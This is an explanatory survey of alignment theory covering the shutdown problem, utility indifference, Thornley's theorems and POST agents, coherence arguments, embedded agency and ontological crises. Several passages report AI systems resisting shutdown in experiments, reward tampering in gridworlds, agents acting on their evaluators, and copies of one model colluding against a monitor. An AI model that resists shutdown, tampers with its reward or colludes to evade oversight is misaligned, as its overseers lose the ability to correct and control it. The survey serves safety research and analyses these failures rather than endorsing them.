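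But this agent is also indifferent to whether the things it builds obey shutdown commands. For example, it might be writing software for heavy machinery, where a version that obeys these commands takes slightly more effort. The obedient version gives a U_N of 9.9 and a U_S of 2, while the disobedient one gives a U_N of 10 and a U_S of −1,000, because the machinery would keep running after a shutdown. For the disobedient version, the correction rises to 1,010 and cancels the entire penalty, so the agent compares 9.9 with 10 and builds the disobedient machinery. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will make this choice however little effort it saves and however large the loss under U_S. *Human Control* (2023), a later formal treatment, separates the agent's decision to obey from whether it and its subagents have actually shut down.

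The correction also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose the agent receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 after tails as well. Since it would get 10 either way, the agent builds the arm. With higher stakes, it could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown after every disappointing result.

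Variants of the method also have problems. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with subagents but makes the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad bets. They expected an agent explicitly penalized for deception to look for forms of deception that the penalty's definition missed. They also doubted that uncertainty about its utility function would make an agent correctable. If programmers tell it to learn what satisfies people internally, it may conclude that drugging them works best, and it will then resist anyone who tries to stop it. They thought that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem, in which the agent acts as though pressing the button after bad luck prevents the bad luck. But they saw the machinery problem as closely tied to the method's central idea. They wrote that further solutions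 might have to abandon utility maximization altogether, although they didn't know what would replace it.

### Which preferences cause the trouble

The failure of one formula does not rule out a better one. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three more general theorems about which conditions on an agent's preferences produce the bad behaviour. They cover a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximizers.

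In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and each choice changes only the chance of a press. If the agent prefers what it expects after no press to what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to prevent one. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one. The proof needs six conditions, and the most important is that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X. The agent must also think at least one step ahead, have transitive preferences, and rank two options the same way whatever else is available. Finally, it must not care whether probability moves between options it regards as equally good, or about the act of tampering with the button in itself.

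This list omits Completeness, Continuity and the full Independence axiom, so an agent can violate expected-utility theory in several ways and still resist shutdown.

The Second Theorem adds the assumption of completeness and concerns how often an agent has any preference about the button. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts for people. It can shut down early or late, having found anything from zero to five facts, and among trajectories of equal length it prefers more facts to fewer. That gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Suppose the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short trajectory and three in a long one. Since it prefers four facts to three in a long trajectory, transitivity makes it prefer the long trajectory with four to the short one with three. Thornley shows that the agent can be indifferent in at most six pairs and must have a preference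 in at least 30. So an agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually care whether someone presses the button.

The agent will also give up something now to control the shutdown button later, and under the Third Theorem, more patient agents give up more. In Thornley's example, a fact-finder patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first would sacrifice those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. Making the agent less patient would reduce the danger, but also the agent's usefulness.

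Thornley then asks which condition designers could remove. An agent that doesn't think ahead is useless, and one that doesn't care about its chances is hardly sensible. Utility indifference makes preferences depend on the available options, and has the defects that Soares and colleagues found. Training an aversion to tampering seems more natural, but there are many ways to interfere with a button, including persuasion, threats and decoys. Designers couldn't be confident that the agent had learned a general aversion rather than a list of forbidden tricks, or that the aversion would hold when the agent had a lot to gain by tampering.

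Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this gives up on the aversion too early. In Thornley's model, nobody asks the agent to shut down. A request from a worried person is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that cares about good outcomes may want to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also see a difference between ignoring a request and complying with it, even if everything afterwards is the same, so it would not meet the condition about tampering. Thorstad accepts that nobody can guarantee an AI that always does what people want, but thinks this falls far short of showing that an AI would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

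The evidence from existing models is mixed. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. After an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, to put shutdown ahead of everything else, cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. A Google DeepMind team eliminated resistance in three models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. These results support Thorstad's point that requests matter. But the models had only maths problems to lose, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would weigh a request against something it valued highly.

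### Dropping Completeness

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to remove Completeness only for comparisons between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory's length is the time until shutdown. Developers would train agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. The fact-finder would still prefer five facts to four when both trajectories are short or both are long, but it would have no preference between any short trajectory and any long one. All 36 of these short-long pairs would be gaps, and adding another fact to one side would not create a preference.

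With some further conditions, POST makes an agent maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is, a property Thornley calls Neutrality+. Suppose the agent could spend an hour blocking the shutdown button. It would then find fewer facts in a trajectory of any given length, and would gain only a better chance of a long trajectory, which it ignores. So it would leave the button alone. The proposal keeps most of the expected-utility framework and gives up only comparisons between trajectories of different lengths, which could give the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

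*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) would relax more of expected utility theory. It models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which people signal their preferences to an AI that tries to satisfy them. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, which violates the Continuity axiom. An agent with such utilities could rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of finished work.

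Researchers have begun to test POST in small systems. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins in gridworlds, small maps of squares where a button can change how long the game lasts. Their reward function, DReST, pays less when an agent keeps choosing the same length, so the agent does best by varying it. They measure how evenly it does so with

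Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

where L is the length of the trajectory. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer length 90% of the time scores about 0.47. To measure usefulness, they divide the coins the agent collects at each length by the most it could collect in that time, then average over the lengths it chooses. The trained agents learned to be both neutral and useful.

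In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to larger reinforcement-learning agents and language models. On new test maps, DReST agents scored 11% or 17% higher on usefulness than agents trained in the ordinary way, depending on the training algorithm. An October 2026 update to the paper disclosed that the order of the options had partly driven some of the earlier language-model results. The researchers reran the experiments on four bigger models, randomizing the order of the options and letting the models reason before answering. They again found that the models remained neutral and useful in situations they had not seen in training.

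But this measure of usefulness ignores the value of having more time. Thorstad describes a gridworld in which pressing a button adds three steps to a game that would otherwise last two. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, yet gets a perfect usefulness score because it does as well as possible at each length. Its loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. An 11% gain on it therefore doesn't show that an agent would get more done overall.

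This drawback is also the most obvious reason to expect training to push agents back towards complete preferences. A developer who rewards total coins will reward every step towards preferring the long game. DReST has to reward agents for not having that preference, and the developer has to keep choosing it over a reward that would produce more work.

An agent might also have its own reasons to fill some gaps in its preferences. Suppose it will face one of two situations with equal probability. In one, it has a short trajectory with four facts and can switch to a long one with five. In the other, it has a long trajectory with four facts and can switch to a short one with five. Because it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, it might refuse both offers. But committing to accept both would guarantee five facts instead of four and leave the chance of a long trajectory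 at one half. The agent would then choose as though it cared only about the number of facts, as an agent with complete preferences might. However, it gains only because the two switches offset each other's effect on the chance of a long trajectory. An agent that could only ever switch to a longer trajectory would gain nothing, by its own standards, from committing to do so.

### The argument that capable agents must be coherent

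Many alignment researchers have thought that no such gap could last. They rely on *coherence arguments*, which claim that anyone who violates the axioms will lose things they value. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the classic example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. This person will pay a little for each swap, go round the circle and end up with the original fruit and less money. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

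1. Unless an agent's choices fit expected-utility theory, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none.
2. Highly capable agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of highly capable agents will fit expected-utility theory.
4. Agents of that kind pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

Thornley, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list among recent critics of expected-utility theory as a standard for AI, rejects the opening premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that choices fitting the axioms also fit the expected-utility formula. It has nothing in it about losing money or pursuing dominated strategies. Showing that violations lead to either outcome requires a separate argument for each axiom, with further assumptions about how the agent behaves.

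The argument for Completeness is weak. Take an agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has a gap between B and each of them. If it holds A, it may swap A for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B. It may then swap B for A−, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. It has now traded A for something it likes less. But its preferences never required it to make both swaps, and it can prevent the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, it can follow this rule without acting against a preference. An agent with gaps needs some memory and foresight to avoid exploitation, but a highly capable agent would presumably have both. Completeness also matters for the other three axioms, because the most careful arguments of this kind for them assume it.

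Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disputes the last step. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out his objection and replies to it. Shah argues that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each exact history of the world and 0 to anything else. But it isn't pursuing anything, and it won't resist shutdown. If every behaviour is compatible with maximizing expected utility, knowing that an AI does so can't show that it is dangerous.

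Grace accepts that coherence rules nothing out, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. In one of her examples, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 plan that adds morning classes, and then saves a dollar by agreeing to go only in the evening. We could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the assistant actually wants good memberships and low prices, and weighs them differently from one choice to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. That gives it a reason to change and its makers a similar reason to change it, and a more consistent competitor may replace it. Grace expects agents reformed in this way to resemble what they were before, but to have less internal conflict and pursue their goals more effectively, and she expects few to end up like the twitching robot.

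This reply is persuasive as an account of pressure toward coherence, though Grace admits that the strength of that pressure is unknown. Humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts adds that an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, expects a loss large enough to bother with, treats that loss as a reason to become coherent, and can change its preferences. The pressure is also stronger for some axioms than others. Someone with circular preferences loses money each time they trade around the circle, while someone whose preferences leave some options unranked can avoid exploitation by following a rule.

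The argument that coherent agents are dangerous also depends on the premise that they care about outcomes in the world. The axioms don't imply this, but developers may train agents to care about outcomes. They increasingly train AI agents on whether a task succeeded, and a system that only twitched would score badly even if its behavior satisfied the axioms.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw the wider conclusion that expected-utility theory is unnecessary for rational agency, because an agent can avoid exploitation without preferences that fit together globally. They also think the theory is insufficient, because it does not settle which preferences are acceptable or explain how reasons should shape them, so a perfectly coherent agent could want something monstrous. They propose tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't combine into one utility function over everything.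 This design is attractive for systems with narrow jobs, but it is less clear that it would survive in an agent that runs for months and has to trade its tasks against one another, because someone will want those trade-offs made consistently.

### Measuring coherence in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in existing language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, asked models which of two they preferred, and fitted a utility to each outcome from the answers. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences less than 1% of the time. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. This is evidence that something like a utility function can appear without anyone designing one.

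It is poor evidence about Completeness, though, because the question forces even a model with a gap between two outcomes to choose one. The researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always picked the first would look indifferent. To tell indifference from a gap, they would need the sweetening test, which makes one option slightly better and checks whether the tie breaks. The correction by Cullen and colleagues shows how easily the order of options can affect such measurements.

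Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of stated preferences. They ran models on the same tasks many times and divided the errors into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which doesn't:

Incoherence = Variance / (Bias² + Variance)

A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0 for incoherence, and one whose errors scatter around the right answer scores 1. In every task and frontier model they tested, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They concluded that scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherence, and that accidents may be more likely than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

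The two papers can both be right. A model may rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire and still drift from its goal during a long task, as people do. Variance in performance also doesn't in itself violate the axioms, since an agent with perfectly stable preferences will make erratic mistakes if the work is too hard for it. Both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, which can keep to a goal through much longer tasks.

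### Optional or forced?

A designer of capable agents is not logically required to make them expected-utility maximizers. The theorem has four premises, and a designer can reject any of them. The best-developed argument against gaps in an agent's preferences fails if the agent remembers what it has turned down. The coin-collecting agents show that training can produce something close to the required gaps, at least on a small scale.

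The practical pressure towards maximizing expected utility is harder to dismiss, because developers want agents that finish long tasks, use extra time well and don't waste resources. Rewarding those qualities favours consistent trade-offs across most of what an agent does. Proposals like Thornley's, which keep the assumption for ordinary work and drop it only for shutdown, require developers to resist that pressure when it comes to shutdown. Thorstad's example shows that doing so can have serious drawbacks.

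Dropping the assumption would not solve the shutdown problem by itself either. The failures of utility indifference came from a particular way of joining two utility functions, so they are limited evidence against other approaches. But the First Theorem also applies to agents with incomplete preferences, as long as they prefer staying on to shutting down. A solution therefore depends on whether an agent lacks that preference, and whether it still lacks it after its developers train it further to get more done. Researchers could test this by rewarding DReST-trained agents for total coins and measuring how quickly their neutrality disappears.

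## The assumption of a sharp boundary between agent and environment

In the shutdown problem, the agent can interfere with the button, the programmers and the machines it builds, but never with its own utility function, because the model puts that function outside the world the agent acts on. This separation is called a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who thought of the mind as separate from the physical world. In real AI systems, however, goals, memories and reasoning are all states of physical computers, and a capable enough agent could find ways to change them.

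### The agent-environment model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the loop between agent and environment the field's "central picture". At each step, the agent receives information about the environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward and new information.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which applies the model to AI agents on mobile devices, defines the two sides as functions:

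agent: history → a probability for each possible action

environment: history and latest action → a probability for each possible observation

The history is the record of past actions and observations. The designer fixes the possible actions and observations in advance, and nothing else passes between the agent and the environment. In this model, the environment turns actions into rewards, and the agent's task is to find the actions that produce the most reward.

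Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best-known theoretical agent of this kind. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations, and gives a program q with a length of ℓ(q) bits a weight of

2^(−ℓ(q))

so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that don't fit its history, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the rest. No computer can calculate AIXI's choices exactly, but a computer could run any of the environments it considers. AIXI is therefore missing from its own list of things that might exist.

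### What the model leaves out

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and is not in the game. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it is trying to change. They list four ways in which its position is different:

- It has no well-defined input and output channels. If an exact copy of the agent is running elsewhere, for example, it is unclear whether the agent controls one action or two.
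- It is smaller than its environment, so it can't hold a complete model of the world in its memory.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself, so it has to judge whether a changed version would still pursue its goals.
- It consists of parts similar to those of the environment. Some of them may end up working against the agent's goals.

These problems are connected. A world much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, and an agent can improve itself only because it has parts to change.

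A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict well. Many of the guarantees for this method assume that one of the hypotheses is true, but an agent much smaller than the world usually can't ensure this. *Embedded Agency* explains that, without this assumption, the agent's predictions will still never be much worse overall than those of its best hypothesis. If that hypothesis started with a weight of 1/8, the agent's total loss, measured in bits, will exceed the hypothesis's by at most 3. But the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may be wrong about what causes what, which is a serious defect in something that has to choose actions as well as make predictions.

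### A reward that the agent can change

The simplest way for the boundary to fail is for the agent to reach its own reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study this on a small map of squares. The agent is supposed to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

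D and K each have a square on the map, and each value switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its square. Both values start out wrong, so the agent gets rewards for rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user sets D to +1 and K to −1, as intended.

Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, with room for all three in the goal area. If the agent accepts the correction and does its job, it gets 1 per step. If it avoids the user and delivers both rocks, it gets 2. If it sets both D and K to +1 and delivers everything, it gets 3. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will choose the third option, and Everitt and colleagues find the same behaviour in the optimal agent on their map.

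Under the standard model, this isn't cheating, because the two special squares are part of the environment like any others. Stepping on them is tampering only because the designers think of those squares as the reward function. In July 2026, AI agents acted on the systems that were evaluating them, as the independent evaluator METR (2026) reported that August.

One possible repair is to make the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. A plan to change the function then gets no credit for the higher rewards that would follow. But if the agent foresees that a correction would make it work against its present goal, it has a reason to prevent the correction. On the map, it avoids the user, keeps the faulty function and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that plans as though its goal will never change. It makes no effort to avoid the user, so it gets the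 correction and gathers diamonds.

Another repair, used in *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), is to have the agent treat the user's true reward function as unknown and learn about it. On the map, an agent that trusts the user goes straight to the user's square to find out what to collect.

The first kind of repair works only if the reward function is private, meaning that it can't affect the world except through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Learning from the user requires similar privacy for the data the user provides. So the repairs still need a boundary, but only around the reward function or the user's data instead of the whole agent.

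### The five-and-ten problem

An embedded agent can also run into trouble by reasoning about itself. Suppose an agent that wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays whatever amount the agent takes. The agent spends some time looking for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that $5 pays more than $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

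One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. Yet Demski and Garrabrant show that it takes the $5 if it searches for long enough. The reason has to do with "if" in formal logic, where "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". Then:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof and takes the $5, as its rule requires.
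2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, simply because its "if" clause is false.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The logical system that the agent uses can prove this too.
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, concerns systems that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". It shows that such a system can also prove P. So the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

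Taking the $5 is what makes P true, and the agent never discovers what the $10 would have paid.

Some readers think the example is rigged. According to *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, the agent's rule amounts to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", which is a poor reason to take it. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* doubts that the result is interesting if the agent is looking for one arbitrary statement instead of the best choice.

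Demski and Garrabrant concede that they cheated slightly by making $10 the default. A fairer agent would look at short proofs first and act on the first one that compares the two options. It would take the $10, because the genuine proof is short. But if somebody rewrites the world's code to do the same thing in a way that is harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly does, and the agent can choose wrongly again.

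Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. To evaluate the $10, the agent needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the $10, which it calculates by dividing by the probability that it takes the $10. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it has to divide zero by zero. A possible fix is for the agent to sometimes take an unexpected option at random to learn what happens. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses this fix for agents that assign probabilities to mathematical claims.

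But doing something once at random may have different results from doing it as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might not hurt the applicant's chances of being hired, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but an applicant who planned to steal would not get the job.

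Demski and Garrabrant use the example of an agent turning down a $10 bill to illustrate that theorists can't yet explain how an agent should compare its options when its own choice is one of the facts it is reasoning about. They are not predicting that advanced AI will do this. The video-game player avoids the problem because the player's choice comes from outside the game. The $10 example is a good reason to be careful with safety proofs that treat an AI's choices as coming from outside its environment, but it is weak evidence about how trained systems will behave.

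### Proposals that rely on the boundary

Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, lists eight alignment problems that would benefit from a better account of boundaries. One is *boxing*, which confines an AI to a few restricted output channels. Boxing fails if the AI can affect the world through a channel that its designers overlooked. Another is *impact regularization*, which penalizes an AI for changing its environment. If the AI rewrites its own software or starts a copy of itself on another machine, the size of the penalty depends on whether its designers counted the software or the copy as part of the environment.

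Training on reward assumes that the agent can't interfere with the reward process, and CIRL assumes that people's behaviour is genuine evidence of what they want. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual model of that behaviour, Boltzmann rationality, doesn't cover data the agent has corrupted, so the agent could mistake the results of its own interference for people's wishes.

A *quantilizer* limits how hard an AI optimizes by having it pick at random from the best-looking fraction f of a set of actions that people trust, rather than take the action that looks best. If the AI's estimates for the whole set are wrong by c on average, it will overestimate the action it picks by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.01 and f = 0.1, the limit is 0.1. But this helps only while the agent keeps using the procedure, and according to *Embedded Agency*, it has no special reason to do so when it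 improves itself or builds another agent. Utility indifference had a similar weakness in the example of the disobedient machinery.

In *Amplification*, many simulated copies of a trusted reasoner split up a hard question and answer the pieces. The method needs a reliable way to divide the work, because a copy that runs a very large search could create a process with aims of its own.

All these proposals rely on the boundary, but not all on the same part of it. Finding every channel out of a box would not stop a quantilizer from rewriting itself. If two proposals fail because the agent can corrupt the feedback it learns from, their failures should count as little more than one. An overlooked channel out of a box and a quantilizer that modifies itself are closer to two separate failures, even though a critic could blame both on the Cartesian boundary.

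### How good is the approximation?

Everitt and colleagues defend the standard model even though they study how it fails. People, animals and robots are more or less free to choose their actions, which is most of what the model requires of an agent. The environment can also be as large as the designer likes, up to the whole physical universe. When the standard model left out something important, they added the reward function to the environment and worked out the consequences, without a complete theory of embedded agency. This is a sensible way to use an approximation, but it works only for things designers think to add.

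Demski and Garrabrant agree that AIXI is useful for understanding agents that roughly fit its assumptions. But they argue that an embedded agent also faces problems that a better approximation to AIXI would not solve. The five-and-ten problem, for example, arises even when the agent's world is a few lines of code that it knows completely.

Language models seem to fit the standard model especially well. They take in text as a sequence of small units called tokens and output a probability for each possible next token. Developers can also know exactly what the environment contains. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates practice environments for AI agents, notes that an agent reading emails and using online services faces an effectively infinite range of situations, but the environment itself is just a few mock databases.

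This defence is right about the interface, but a precise interface doesn't limit what the text can do once it leaves the model. A model that can run commands may change the program that scores it, start another copy of itself, or edit files that it will read later. The tokens are still well defined, but they no longer separate the agent from the things that determine its behaviour. Treating the boundary as sharp is a much better approximation for a model that only answers questions, provided no computer executes its answers.

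### Can a boundary be derived?

Some theorists want to make the boundary a result of the analysis instead of a starting point. Garrabrant, who helped write *Embedded Agency*, later developed a theory of the different ways to divide a world into agent and environment. As Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define it, a frame consists of a set of acts, a set of environment states and a function that gives the outcome for each pair. In one of their examples, a driver chooses between two roads, and the numbers show how much she likes each outcome:

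| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Swapping the rows and columns gives another valid frame, in which the weather is the agent and the driver is its environment. A company can be one agent in one frame and several departments in another. The theory makes the boundary explicit and shows how to move it. But within any frame, the agent is still separate from its environment and free to choose. The theory also doesn't specify which frame to use.

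Critch comes closer to deriving a boundary, by measuring how much influence leaks across it. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* divides the state of the world into the system's interior V, an active boundary A that carries its actions, a passive boundary P that carries its perceptions, and the environment E. There are two kinds of leak:

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

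The primes mark the next moment in time, and I(X ; Y | Z) is how much we learn about X from Y if we already know Z. Infiltration is therefore influence from outside that bypasses the system's perceptions, and exfiltration is influence from inside that bypasses its actions. If both are zero at all times, the boundary is perfect. Critch expects real boundaries to be approximate, and also requires the system to make decisions that maintain its boundary.

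On this account, measurement could help determine whether an AI has a boundary, but the answer depends on which histories of the world one measures. A sandbox with a security flaw shows no leak until something exploits the flaw, and a capable AI looking for a way out may be the first to do so.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that there is one correct boundary. If an agent runs on a neural network, we could draw the line around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the agent's best policy may depend on which we choose. They think that whether a system causes its own actions, has a goal and adapts to its surroundings also depends on choices we make. For instance, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work. *An Introduction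 to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a compatible view. It keeps an explicit division between agent and environment but treats it as specific to each agent.

Critics want agency to be a property of the system itself. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that Abel and colleagues make agency depend on the observer's perspective, and looks instead at how a system processes information. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) warns that if an agent needs another agent to define its boundary, the second agent would need a third, leading to an infinite regress.

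Alignment researchers may not need to settle the question of a boundary between agent and environment. In the rocks-and-diamonds map, what counts as tampering depends on where the designers draw a line. They can draw it wherever it is useful, but an agent that only maximizes reward has no reason to respect it.

### Agents that predict themselves

Theorists have recently tried to put the agent inside its own model of the world. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), the environment's dynamics simulate the agent within a finite part of the environment, so the agent is always smaller than its world. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives the combined system of agent and environment its own model, with no outside input.

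The most direct approach is to let AIXI treat its actions as products of the same rules that generate its observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found mixed results for this approach, which researchers had usually assumed would fail. If an adversary chooses the actions, the modified AIXI may never reliably learn an environment that repeats its latest action back to it. However, a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment, even against an adversary. Neither result shows how well the agent would do when choosing its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of another version, *reflective AIXI*, which can reason about agents as powerful as itself but still assumes unlimited computing power.

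Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, design agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent in it, so what the agent does can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If an agent thinks its copy will make the same choice as it does with probability q, it expects

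3q from cooperating

q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q from defecting

so it cooperates if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Classical game theory tells both copies to defect, because neither choice causes the other.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents settle into near-optimal behaviour given their beliefs, as long as the true universe is among their hypotheses. They show that idealized agents with unlimited computing power can meet this condition. They also see a resemblance to current AI agents, whose underlying models learn to predict actions and observations together. If current agents reason this way, copies of one model could cooperate without communicating. That would be useful in a negotiation, but dangerous if a developer were relying on one copy to report another's misconduct.

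## The assumption that the concepts in a goal stay fixed

An agent that is smaller than its world can never model it completely, so it has to keep revising its model. This is a problem if its developers defined its goal using concepts that it later drops. Suppose they build an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four others. The definition works while the AI describes the world in atoms. Then it learns that a carbon atom consists of six protons, some electrons and a varying number of neutrons. It now has to decide whether crystals with extra neutrons count as diamond, but it can still identify the carbon atoms. If it later adopts a quantum description in which atoms are not basic objects, its model may contain nothing that clearly corresponds to "carbon atom", in which case it can no longer work out from the goal what to make.

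Theorists call this an *ontological crisis*. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the similar example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and whose model defines temperature by the movement of atoms.

Developers could prevent the crisis by never letting the AI's ontology change, but de Blanc points out that such an agent would not be very powerful. They could also state the goal in terms of what the AI's sensors receive, as AIXI's designer did, because the set of possible inputs stays the same even when the AI's explanation of them changes. But a reward signal is only a proxy for what people want done in the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining utility over the agent's learned model of its environment, so that the agent gains nothing by deceiving its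 own senses. But the agent will keep changing that model, so the original difficulty returns.

### Translating a goal into a new ontology

Let O₀ be the set of states in the agent's old model and O₁ the set in its new one. The developers wrote a utility function U that gives a number to every state in O₀ and to nothing in O₁. De Blanc proposes to fill the gap with a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so φ(t | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t. The utility of a new state is then the average over the old states it might correspond to:

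U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)

This leaves the choice of φ. De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states, where the agent's actions change the state and each state produces observations, both with known probabilities. The map should depend on how the states behave and ignore what anyone has named them. To find it, de Blanc adds a second map from old states back to new ones, and checks how well each model can stand in for the other:

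1. Translate a state of the new model into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back.
3. Compare the result with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the opposite direction, and compare what the two models predict the agent will observe.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures each difference. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The best pair of maps is the one with the smallest total divergence.

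In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. A simple search, which de Blanc ran ten times because it sometimes got stuck on poor answers, matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one. It matched the new middle place about equally with the two old inner places. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and the other places have 0, as one would hope. The same map handles a graded goal sensibly. If the four old places had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

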